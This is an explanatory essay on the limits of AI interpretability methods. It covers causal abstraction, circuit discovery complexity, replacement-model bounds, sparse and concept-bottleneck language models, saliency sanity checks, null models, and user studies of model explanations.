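*Causal abstraction* formalizes the idea that a coarse description can be true of a detailed system. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named steps and chooses a mapping between those steps and the network's activations. The researcher then repeatedly transplants the activations for one step from one run into another, as in the XOR example, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of correct predictions.

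Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible mapping, every algorithm for a task can get a perfect score on this test with any network that solves the task. The test then cannot show which algorithm the network uses. The proof makes five assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as all possible texts are. Each layer must preserve enough information to identify the input and be able to lead to every possible output. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. It must also solve the task, so the theorem does not show that a translation network can match a chess algorithm.

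The proof works because each input produces distinct activations. A complicated enough mapping can identify the input from these activations, compute what the algorithm would do next, and output activations that make the later layers produce that result. The mapping then implements the algorithm, and the network only supplies the inputs and outputs.

The two small XOR networks are exceptions because they discard information. Network 1 has the same pair of activations whether only A or only B is true, so no mapping can recover "A and not B" from them. Network 2 has the same activations when both statements are true and when neither is, so no mapping can recover "A and B". Such clear exclusions are less likely in large networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost always preserve the input at every layer before training, if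 one ignores rounding.

They also found such mappings in practice, on a task about who received something. If a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm matched language models perfectly, even when the models were untrained and could not do the task. Untrained networks are a useful control in other experiments too, because an algorithm found in random weights probably comes from the method used to find it, not from the network.

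Researchers can guard against this in two ways, though neither is certain to work. They can test the mapping on new material. The flexible mappings worked on new sentences but failed when those contained names that were not in the training data. Researchers can also use only linear mappings, whose scores in Sutter's experiments rose roughly in step with the model's real ability. But even these sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, and there is growing evidence that networks do not store all information linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is independent reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be.

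### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if researchers agree on what counts as a circuit, they may be unable to find the best one. Suppose someone wants the smallest set of neurons that can produce the loan network's refusals on its own. The network has two layers of 100 neurons each, so there are 2²⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A computer that tested a trillion sets every second would need more than 10⁴⁰ years to test them all.

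Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, given standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method is always fast for many versions of circuit discovery. This holds for plain layered networks, and often even when an approximate answer is acceptable. Some more modest questions about circuits do have fast methods.

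An earlier paper, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), analyzes the kind of circuit neuroscientists study, in which signals can loop back. It proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of neurons is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Finding a set within a modest factor of the smallest size is also PSPACE-hard.

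These results rule out a fast method that always finds the best circuit, but researchers can still find good ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image networks and prove that each one agrees with the full network over a whole range of inputs, not just the images tested. However, the algorithms can miss a minimal circuit, so the ones they find may include unnecessary neurons. This may be acceptable to an engineer repairing a fault, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to claim that every part of the circuit has a role.

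### Guarantees for replacement models

Many researchers study a replacement model, a more readable model built to imitate the original network's internal computation, instead of searching the original network. Sparse autoencoders are one kind and reconstruct a layer's activations, while transcoders imitate the calculation that the layer performs. Findings from either kind apply to the original network only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

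In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) set a range for each activation entering a layer and compute a bound on how much the layer's replacement can differ from the original within those ranges. They prove that the true difference never exceeds this bound. However, the bound may be much larger than the true difference, and it covers one layer at a time.

So far the guarantees are weak. For a sparse autoencoder on the sixth layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the median bound was about 11 when each activation could vary by 0.01 and about 320 when it could vary by 0.1. Retraining the autoencoder to reduce the bound cut it by roughly 90% over the ranges that rewording a sentence produces, but raised it to about 30 at the smallest fixed range.

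Ladner and Althoff also tested whether the 20 strongest features stay the same when someone replaces a single word with a synonym. They searched for the worst case within the range of activations that such changes span. On average across its layers, GPT-2's autoencoder kept roughly 11 of the 20, while the one for Google's Gemma 2 2B kept 17 or 18. In one example, features about biology disappeared from a request about culturing a sample, and an auditor who relied on them might have let the request through. However, the activations found in this search need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. Some of the instability may also come from the original model. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the synonym substitutions, and a faithful replacement for the model should change when the model does.

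Even a tight bound would not make the explanation complete. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement with too few features may have no feature for a dangerous behaviour.

### Explanations tested by proof

Small networks trained on group operations show that an explanation can look settled and still need revision. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that combine to give other operations in the collection, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Researchers give a network two shuffles and train it to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 pairs, and mathematicians understand the task completely.

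Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiply two matrices to combine two shuffles, and compare the product with each possible answer. Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They concluded instead that neurons sort the shuffles into families, such as all those that move the top card to third place, and that the network uses these families to narrow down the answer. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed and proposed an explanation that partly unifies the two.

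All three teams had access to every weight, and the first two had experimental support for their explanations. Conflicting explanations are to be expected if several algorithms can fit the same evidence. Language models may be even harder to explain correctly, because nobody knows the correct algorithm in advance and the networks are millions of times larger.

Wu and colleagues supported their revision with a stricter test, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The test uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input always proves this without any understanding, but for a network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, it takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. Suppose a researcher believes that the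 network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the one with the most attention. The first half of this claim concerns pairs of numbers, and there are only 64² = 4,096 pairs, so a much shorter proof may be enough if the claim is right.

The proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation does not cover. A poor explanation therefore makes the proof longer or the guarantee weaker, but it cannot make the guarantee false. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. The main obstacle was noise, meaning many small errors without any pattern. These errors hardly affect the network's accuracy, but a proof must assume that they add up in the worst possible way.

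On shuffles of five cards, Wu and colleagues used their explanation to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, with a proof about three times faster than checking every pair. They could not obtain any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the newest explanation is better but still incomplete, since more than half of the networks fell short of that guarantee.

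Apart from proofs about a single trained network, most results here concern the worst case among all networks that meet certain assumptions, and they don't show how often that case occurs. For example, checking a property of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Yet Ladner and Althoff's software, which accepts looser bounds in exchange for speed, took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Similarly, researchers could not have predicted from the theorem about SHAP how badly it would do on the eight datasets, so they had to train the networks and measure it.

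## Models built to be understood

The mathematical limits on post-hoc explanation matter less if a model needs no separate explanation. Rudin, who argued that post-hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases, builds models that people can read directly and tries to make them as accurate as opaque ones.

### Three rules and COMPAS

One of these models predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. An algorithm called CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, produced it from records in Broward County, Florida. This is the entire model:

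| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| If the person is male and aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has 2 or 3 prior offences | Arrest |
| Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences | Arrest |
| Otherwise | No arrest |

A reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. The model predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but not for a 24-year-old with the same record. A defendant can check the prediction in seconds and can object to it, for example because the first rule treats young men differently from young women.

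COMPAS, the secret risk score used by courts, comes with a questionnaire of more than 130 items. Rudin reports that COMPAS and the interpretable model had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests on the Broward County data. Each was right only about two-thirds of the time, so the secret model was no more accurate on this task. The comparison covers a single county, and neither model measures crime directly, since arrests also depend on where the police patrol.

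CORELS looks for the rule list that minimizes the share of people it misclassifies plus a small penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than one prediction in a hundred. There are too many possible lists to test one by one, but the algorithm can reject many at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 34% of people, for a total of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. Another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 36%. Later rules can't undo those errors, because the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. Every list with this beginning therefore totals at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so CORELS discards them all. Once it has searched or discarded every possible beginning, it has proved that no list made from the same conditions has a lower total than the best one it found.

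Scorecards, such as the five-line one for home-equity loans, require a different search. If each of 23 facts could receive any whole number of points from −5 to 5, there would be about 9 × 10²³ possible scorecards. A shortcut is to fit a model with fractional weights and round them, but this can delete useful facts. Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0 round to 0, 0, 0 and 2, whereas multiplying them all by 2.5 first gives exactly 1, 1, 1 and 5. FasterRisk, the algorithm behind the five-line scorecard, tries many such multipliers and rounds the weights one at a time to limit the error this introduces. It also returns a collection of scorecards with similar accuracy, so the lender can choose among them.

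### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin sees the result on re-arrest as part of a wider pattern. In August 2026 she told Scallan that in many loan, criminal-risk and healthcare problems the data are too noisy to support a complicated model (*On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*). Her argument relies on the *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models that fit a dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

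A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. For example, a model with a single weight might count as simple if that weight is a whole number. If the most accurate value is 2.4 and only values between 2.3 and 2.5 are nearly as accurate, the Rashomon set contains no simple model, but if everything from 1.7 to 3.2 is nearly as accurate, it contains both 2 and 3. With many weights, the whole-number models form a grid, and a large Rashomon set is likely to include some points on it.

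Noise makes the region larger. Suppose two models disagree about 100 people out of 1,000, and whether those 100 are arrested again is close to chance. One model gets 55 of them right and the other 45, so their accuracy differs by one percentage point. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The data therefore can't show which model is better, and choosing the simpler one causes no demonstrable loss of accuracy. Rudin and her collaborators have proved several results of this kind, which she says hold under very general conditions.

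Readable models can be more accurate than opaque ones because people can find mistakes in them. Rudin worked with the power company Con Edison on predicting faults in New York's electricity grid, using barely legible repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. An opaque model recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose above anything the opaque methods had achieved. This is one researcher's recollection, without figures, but a standard benchmark would not measure the effect because its data are fixed.

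When a Rashomon set is large, some of its equally accurate scorecards might have approved the refused homeowner's loan. The homeowner can see exactly how the lender's scorecard led to the refusal, but not why the lender had to use that scorecard. Rudin suggests studying the whole set to learn which facts matter in every good model and which matter only in some. A lender could also search the set for a model that meets a fairness requirement.

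The argument from noise gives no reason to expect simple models to do well on data with little noise. In computer code, for example, whether a line needs one closing bracket or two depends entirely on the text before it, so a model that tracks more of that text can predict the brackets more accurately. The claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate is therefore well supported for many tabular datasets about people, but whether it holds for language is an open question.

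### Language models with most connections removed

According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), designs that are transparent by construction were long confined mostly to simple models, which were inadequate for complex language tasks. A list of three rules, for example, cannot predict the next word of arbitrary text. Researchers have recently tried to build language models that are easier to understand by removing most of a network's connections or by adding a layer of named concepts.

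In an ordinary network, each neuron is connected to every neuron in the next layer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI in which each neuron has only a few connections. They did it in four steps:

1. They began with a small transformer similar to GPT-2 and trained it to predict the next piece of text in Python programs.
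2. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and set the others to zero. A weight at zero could return if a later update made it large enough.
3. They reduced the number of surviving weights steadily, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand survived.
4. They also limited the activations, so that about one in four was nonzero at each point where neurons read or wrote information.

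The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A second training procedure selected which parts of the network to keep and froze all the others at their average activations. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation. At equal task performance, the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted Python code about equally well.

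The clearest circuit closes quoted text in Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, whether single or double. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron near the input responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end, where it determines the closing mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), these connections are enough to do the task when everything else is removed, and the model fails without them.

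Another circuit let the researchers predict mistakes. It decides whether to close a list in a program with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Instead of counting open brackets, the model averages a "bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a strange failure on new inputs is a much harder test of an explanation than fitting the examples used to find it.

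These are favourable cases because Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity. Interpreting each one by hand took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit was less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account omits further components with another 1,217 connections. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

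### Checking the circuits

A sparse model is easier to read than an ordinary one, but the small circuit is still a post-hoc explanation, because a separate procedure extracts it after training. That procedure can give misleading results, as *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows. Drori trained small sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then used the procedure to search for a circuit that performs an absurd task, which is to follow a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts.

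The procedure also found circuits that worked differently from the model. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The original model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have been using the first name. In other circuits, parts of the network functioned differently than in the full model.

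Drori concludes that the extraction procedure is flawed, but draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori set the removed parts to zero, which gave smaller circuits in these models, while the OpenAI team replaced them with averages, which Drori thinks may be more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 parts. This criticism applies less to the bracket circuit because the OpenAI team confirmed the circuit's predictions on the complete model. Gao and colleagues accept that their test of faithfulness is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

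Another way to judge a sparse model is to examine its weights directly, without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text this changed the model's predictions. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". The rule passed only if, on ten samples of new text, restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

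| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The difference is large, and about a quarter of the weights with the biggest effects in the sparse models passed. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model did not, and the rules describe only when a weight matters. Someone who knew every rule would still have to work out what the weights do together. Judged by completeness, these models are much easier to interpret than ordinary ones of similar size, but most of each model remains uninterpreted.

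### The cost in compute

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros interfere with this. To match an ordinary model that cost $1 million, a developer would have to spend between $100 million and $1 billion on computing. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the cost "terrible" and says that having to train a new model is another drawback, which he accepts because the circuits come out so clean.

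Making the models wider without adding nonzero weights made them both more capable and more readable. But Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained sparse networks to suggest steps in Lean proofs, with the same depth and width as most of OpenAI's. Even the sparsest of these Lean networks had one nonzero weight in ten, about 100 times the share in OpenAI's sparsest models.

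The OpenAI team hopes to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but doesn't expect to build a leading model this way. Circuits found in the readable models might also appear in larger systems. The team has also begun training sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. A sparse model used like this is a replacement model, so what researchers can learn from it about the original depends on how accurate the bridges are.

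### A layer of named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* makes a network compute its output from intermediate concepts that people have chosen. A lender's network might first estimate "irregular income", "recent missed payments" and "heavy borrowing", then add up points for each to get the applicant's risk. The applicant could read the second step like a scorecard, but the first step, from the application to the concepts, would still be an ordinary network.

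Guide Labs, an AI company, has applied this idea to a language model with about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). In February, the company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced the model as the first that could trace any word it generates to its input, human concepts and its training data. In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) called the model the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

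*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs built Steerling-8B. The team first used AI to tag millions of documents and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes such as sport to tones such as sarcasm. A smaller model then marked which concepts were present in each passage of the training text. Steerling-8B learned both to fill in hidden words and to recognise the marked concepts. Just before each output, it converts its internal state into three parts: known concepts, which have names; unknown concepts, which the model develops by itself; and a residual containing whatever is left. The score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. At most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at a time.

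Suppose the word "goal" gets a score of 10, of which 3 points come from the concept "football", 1 from "live commentary", 5 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual. These contributions are exact, so removing "football" at this final step would lower the score by 3. Only 4 of the 10 points come from named concepts, but the measure that Guide Labs calls "concept contribution" would be 0.9, because it counts known and unknown concepts together. Steerling-8B's concept contribution is 0.893 after its final stage of training, but this figure doesn't show how much of the output comes from named concepts, which could be most of it or very little.

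Everything before this final step is an ordinary opaque network. The concept layer makes up only about 4% of the model's parameters. A reader can learn that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how the network classified the passage as being about football. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

The other two kinds of tracing are weaker. For input words, Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients, one of the methods whose limits Bilodeau and colleagues proved. It avoids one common problem by measuring each word against a "hidden word" marker that appeared throughout its training. For training data, it finds passages that resemble the output. The Guide Labs team states that this measures similarity and does not show that a passage caused the output.

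The names are reasonably good. People who saw the words typical of a concept rated the AI-written names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. In the finished model, a language model acting as judge gave a score of 3.81 out of 5 for how well the words a concept promotes match its name.

Using the concepts to steer the model has been harder. After the main training run, about a third of the 72 concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Further training on steering raised the average score for expressing the chosen concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored only 0.91 on the earlier version, but the text was much more fluent, scoring 1.59 out of 2 for fluency against 1.06 for the improved steering. Prompting is probably still the better choice for someone who only wants text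 about a particular topic, such as football.

### What a name can hide

*Concept leakage* occurs when a concept's strength encodes information that its name doesn't describe. In the lender's network, the concept "irregular income" has a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose applicants with irregular income score 0.80 in one district and 0.90 in another. Both numbers correctly indicate irregular income, but the next step can use the difference to charge applicants in the second district more, while the explanation they see lists "irregular income" and not their postcode.

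Leakage occurs because training rewards concepts for being useful as well as correct, so if extra information in a concept's strength helps predict the next word, training tends to put it there. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The contribution assigned to the concept would still be numerically exact, and removing it would still have the predicted effect. The explanation would therefore be causally valid, but incomplete because it wouldn't mention gender.

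The Guide Labs team tried to prevent this by often replacing the model's own concept strengths with the correct labels during training, so that there was nothing extra to exploit. The team phased this out before training ended because correct labels aren't available when people use the model. It also penalised overlap between known and unknown concepts, but that penalty detects only linear relationships, and it can't detect gender information in "sports" unless an unknown concept also contains it. The team's other three measures don't test for leakage directly either. They check whether the model recognises the right concepts, how much of the score bypasses the concept layer and whether each concept promotes suitable words. A leaking concept could do well on all three.

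The overlap nearly doubled, from 1.55 to 2.86 on the team's scale, during the last stage of training, when the model learned to follow instructions. Developers put almost every language model through such a stage before release, so readability measured earlier may not hold for the version people use.

### How much accuracy a readable language model gives up

Steerling-8B scores within the range of other open models of its size, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The averages below come from seven standard tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

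| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs calls this performance competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That description is fair for the base version, which scores about 6 points below the average of the other six models. The instruction version scores about 12 points below the average of the models it was compared with, and more than 18 points below three of them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models differ in data, design and amount of computation.

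A better test trains the same model with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues did this for many smaller models, across a thousandfold range of computation, and found a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can use named concepts with little loss in performance. However, in the smallest models the concept layer was larger than the rest of the network, which distorts the trend, and the estimates of where the curves level off are very uncertain. The team's forecast for Steerling-8B was close but slightly too optimistic.

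One experiment suggests that the loss in performance is small only because part of the output can bypass the concepts. When the researchers removed the residual, forcing the entire output through known and unknown concepts, performance fell so much that they put it back. Even this stricter version allowed any number of unnamed concepts, so a model limited to the 33,000 named ones would presumably do worse still.

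Guide Labs thinks its results make a readable frontier model feasible, but the OpenAI team considers it infeasible to train one with sparse weights, and researchers at Google DeepMind also doubt that methods of this kind will become efficient enough. Neither group has trained a model near that size, so each has shown only that a smaller model can be made readable to some degree with a given amount of compute. Much of their disagreement comes from how much of the model they want people to read. The OpenAI team wants to follow a computation through every layer, which is what requires the hundredfold increase in compute. Guide Labs makes only the last step readable. With the present list of concepts, its layer would account for less than 1% of a frontier model, and nearly all the rest would be the opaque network that determines which concepts apply.

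## Experiments on post-hoc explanations and the people who use them

While the most capable models remain mostly opaque, anyone who wants to know why they produce an output must rely on post-hoc explanations. Researchers can test whether such an explanation depends on anything the network has learned and whether it helps the people who read it.

### Computing a saliency map and a SHAP value

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind takes three steps:

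1. Run the network on a photograph and record the score of its answer, such as "bird".
2. For each pixel, calculate how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. This rate is the gradient. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, its gradient is 3.
3. Draw a new picture in which the pixels with the largest gradients, positive or negative, are the brightest.

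Other methods change the second step. "Gradient times input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients over a series of images that changes gradually from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the blank image. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network.

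For SHAP, suppose a lender's network uses only two facts. The software runs it with some facts taken from the applicant and the rest from members of the reference group:

| Facts taken from the applicant | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Late payments | 60% |
| Card balances | 50% |
| Both | 90% |

If late payments come first, they add 20 points and card balances then add 30. In the other order, card balances add 10 and late payments add 40. SHAP averages the two orders, giving late payments 30 points and card balances 20, which add up to the full gap of 50. With 23 facts, the table would have about 8.4 million rows, so the software usually takes a sample or uses a shortcut.

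Both procedures produce a result for any network, including one that has never been trained.

### Explaining a network with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. If a method gives much the same map for a network with random weights as for a trained one, the map can't be describing what the trained network learned.

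"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. After each step, it recomputed the saliency maps for the same photographs. The plain gradient map changed, as it should, but Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map however much of the network was randomised.

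Integrated Gradients and gradient times input produce maps whose signs separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. These signs lost all relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird after several more blocks had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the shape of the image stays visible whatever the network computes. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels are zero, so they get zero importance with any network. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network, and its drawings closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

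Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8. The networks memorised the training labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. A doctor shown a map like this could not tell from it that the network was useless on new images.

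These tests can show that a method is inadequate, but a method that passes may still be wrong. Researchers also disagree about what failure means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the choice of images. If an image has only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The paper therefore used images with two objects, a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The same was true of the plain gradient, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

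The two results are compatible. Guided Backpropagation may reflect what a network has learned when the image contains more than one object, but someone looking at one map of a single bird can't tell whether it reflects the network or only the photograph. As the 2021 paper points out, nobody has the "correct" maps to compare with.

### The dead salmon problem

Newer methods analyze the network's internals instead of its inputs, but many of them can also produce seemingly meaningful results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold,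 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false positives.

The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. It reports patterns in the activations that correlate with whether a film review is positive or negative, though a standard statistical correction should remove these correlations. The paper also uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe on the random BERT could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, which is harder to dismiss than the correlations.

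The paper collects similar reports for other methods. Researchers have found neat circuits in random networks, and Sutter's experiments used flexible mappings to match an algorithm to untrained language models. Sparse autoencoders also find features in random networks that look meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the automatic scores researchers use to judge such features fail to separate trained networks from random ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

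The proposed remedy is to compare every finding with a *null model*, which is a version of the network without the mechanism that the researcher hopes to find. The simplest null model has the same layout and random weights. A researcher runs the same analysis on many null models and counts how many of them do at least as well as the real network. The p-value is

(1 + number of null models that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of null models).

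Suppose a probe on the trained network is 80% accurate, and 3 out of 100 random networks reach 80% or more. The p-value is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If none had reached 80%, the p-value would be about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to three standard probing tasks, with 100 null models for each:

| What the probe predicts | Trained network compared with its null models |
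|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | No layer significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech (BERT) | Only the middle layers better |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place (Pythia-160m) | Better by the final layers |

In the first task, every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but that comparison alone doesn't show that BERT represents sentiment throughout. Random networks also do well, because their layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them. A probe can still learn that the numbers produced by "awful" indicate a negative review. Much of the accuracy then comes from the probe and the words themselves, and little from the network.

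The result for places is more encouraging. A probe can account for about 45% of the variation in location using only the vectors that Pythia assigns to words before its first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and clearly better by the end, which is the evidence that they learned something about geography. For sentiment and grammar, the paper concludes only that comparing a probe with guessing can't show that the network computed the information. It doesn't conclude that the other layers lack it.

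The paper also recommends that researchers state how uncertain an explanation is, as clinical trials do for a drug's effect. They would repeat the analysis with other random seeds, data and settings, and report how much the result changes. If several circuits fit the evidence equally well, researchers should report all of them, not only the one the software returned. Null models can't rule out these alternatives, because large networks often contain several routes to the same output, and many incompatible circuits may outperform every random network.

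The paper answers the objection that better methods will make the statistics unnecessary by pointing out that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes, were statistical corrections that researchers introduced case by case. The computation required is also a poor reason to skip the tests, since twenty null models are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, and some kinds of null model need only one extra run of the network. The paper itself calls the random-network test a low bar, which makes it more worrying that published findings have failed it.

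### Guessing apartment prices

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still be useless to its reader. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied readers directly in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a simple formula that added up an amount for each fact about the apartment.

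The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 Americans, recruited online, to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and either showed its formula or hid it. The fifth group had no model. All the groups with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between them came from the presentation. After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each one, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

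People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's output best, so this version was the most understandable by the test of forward simulation. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The last apartment was chosen to make the formula fail. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't, although the cause of the error was on their screen. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices one-tenth as high, had the same result.

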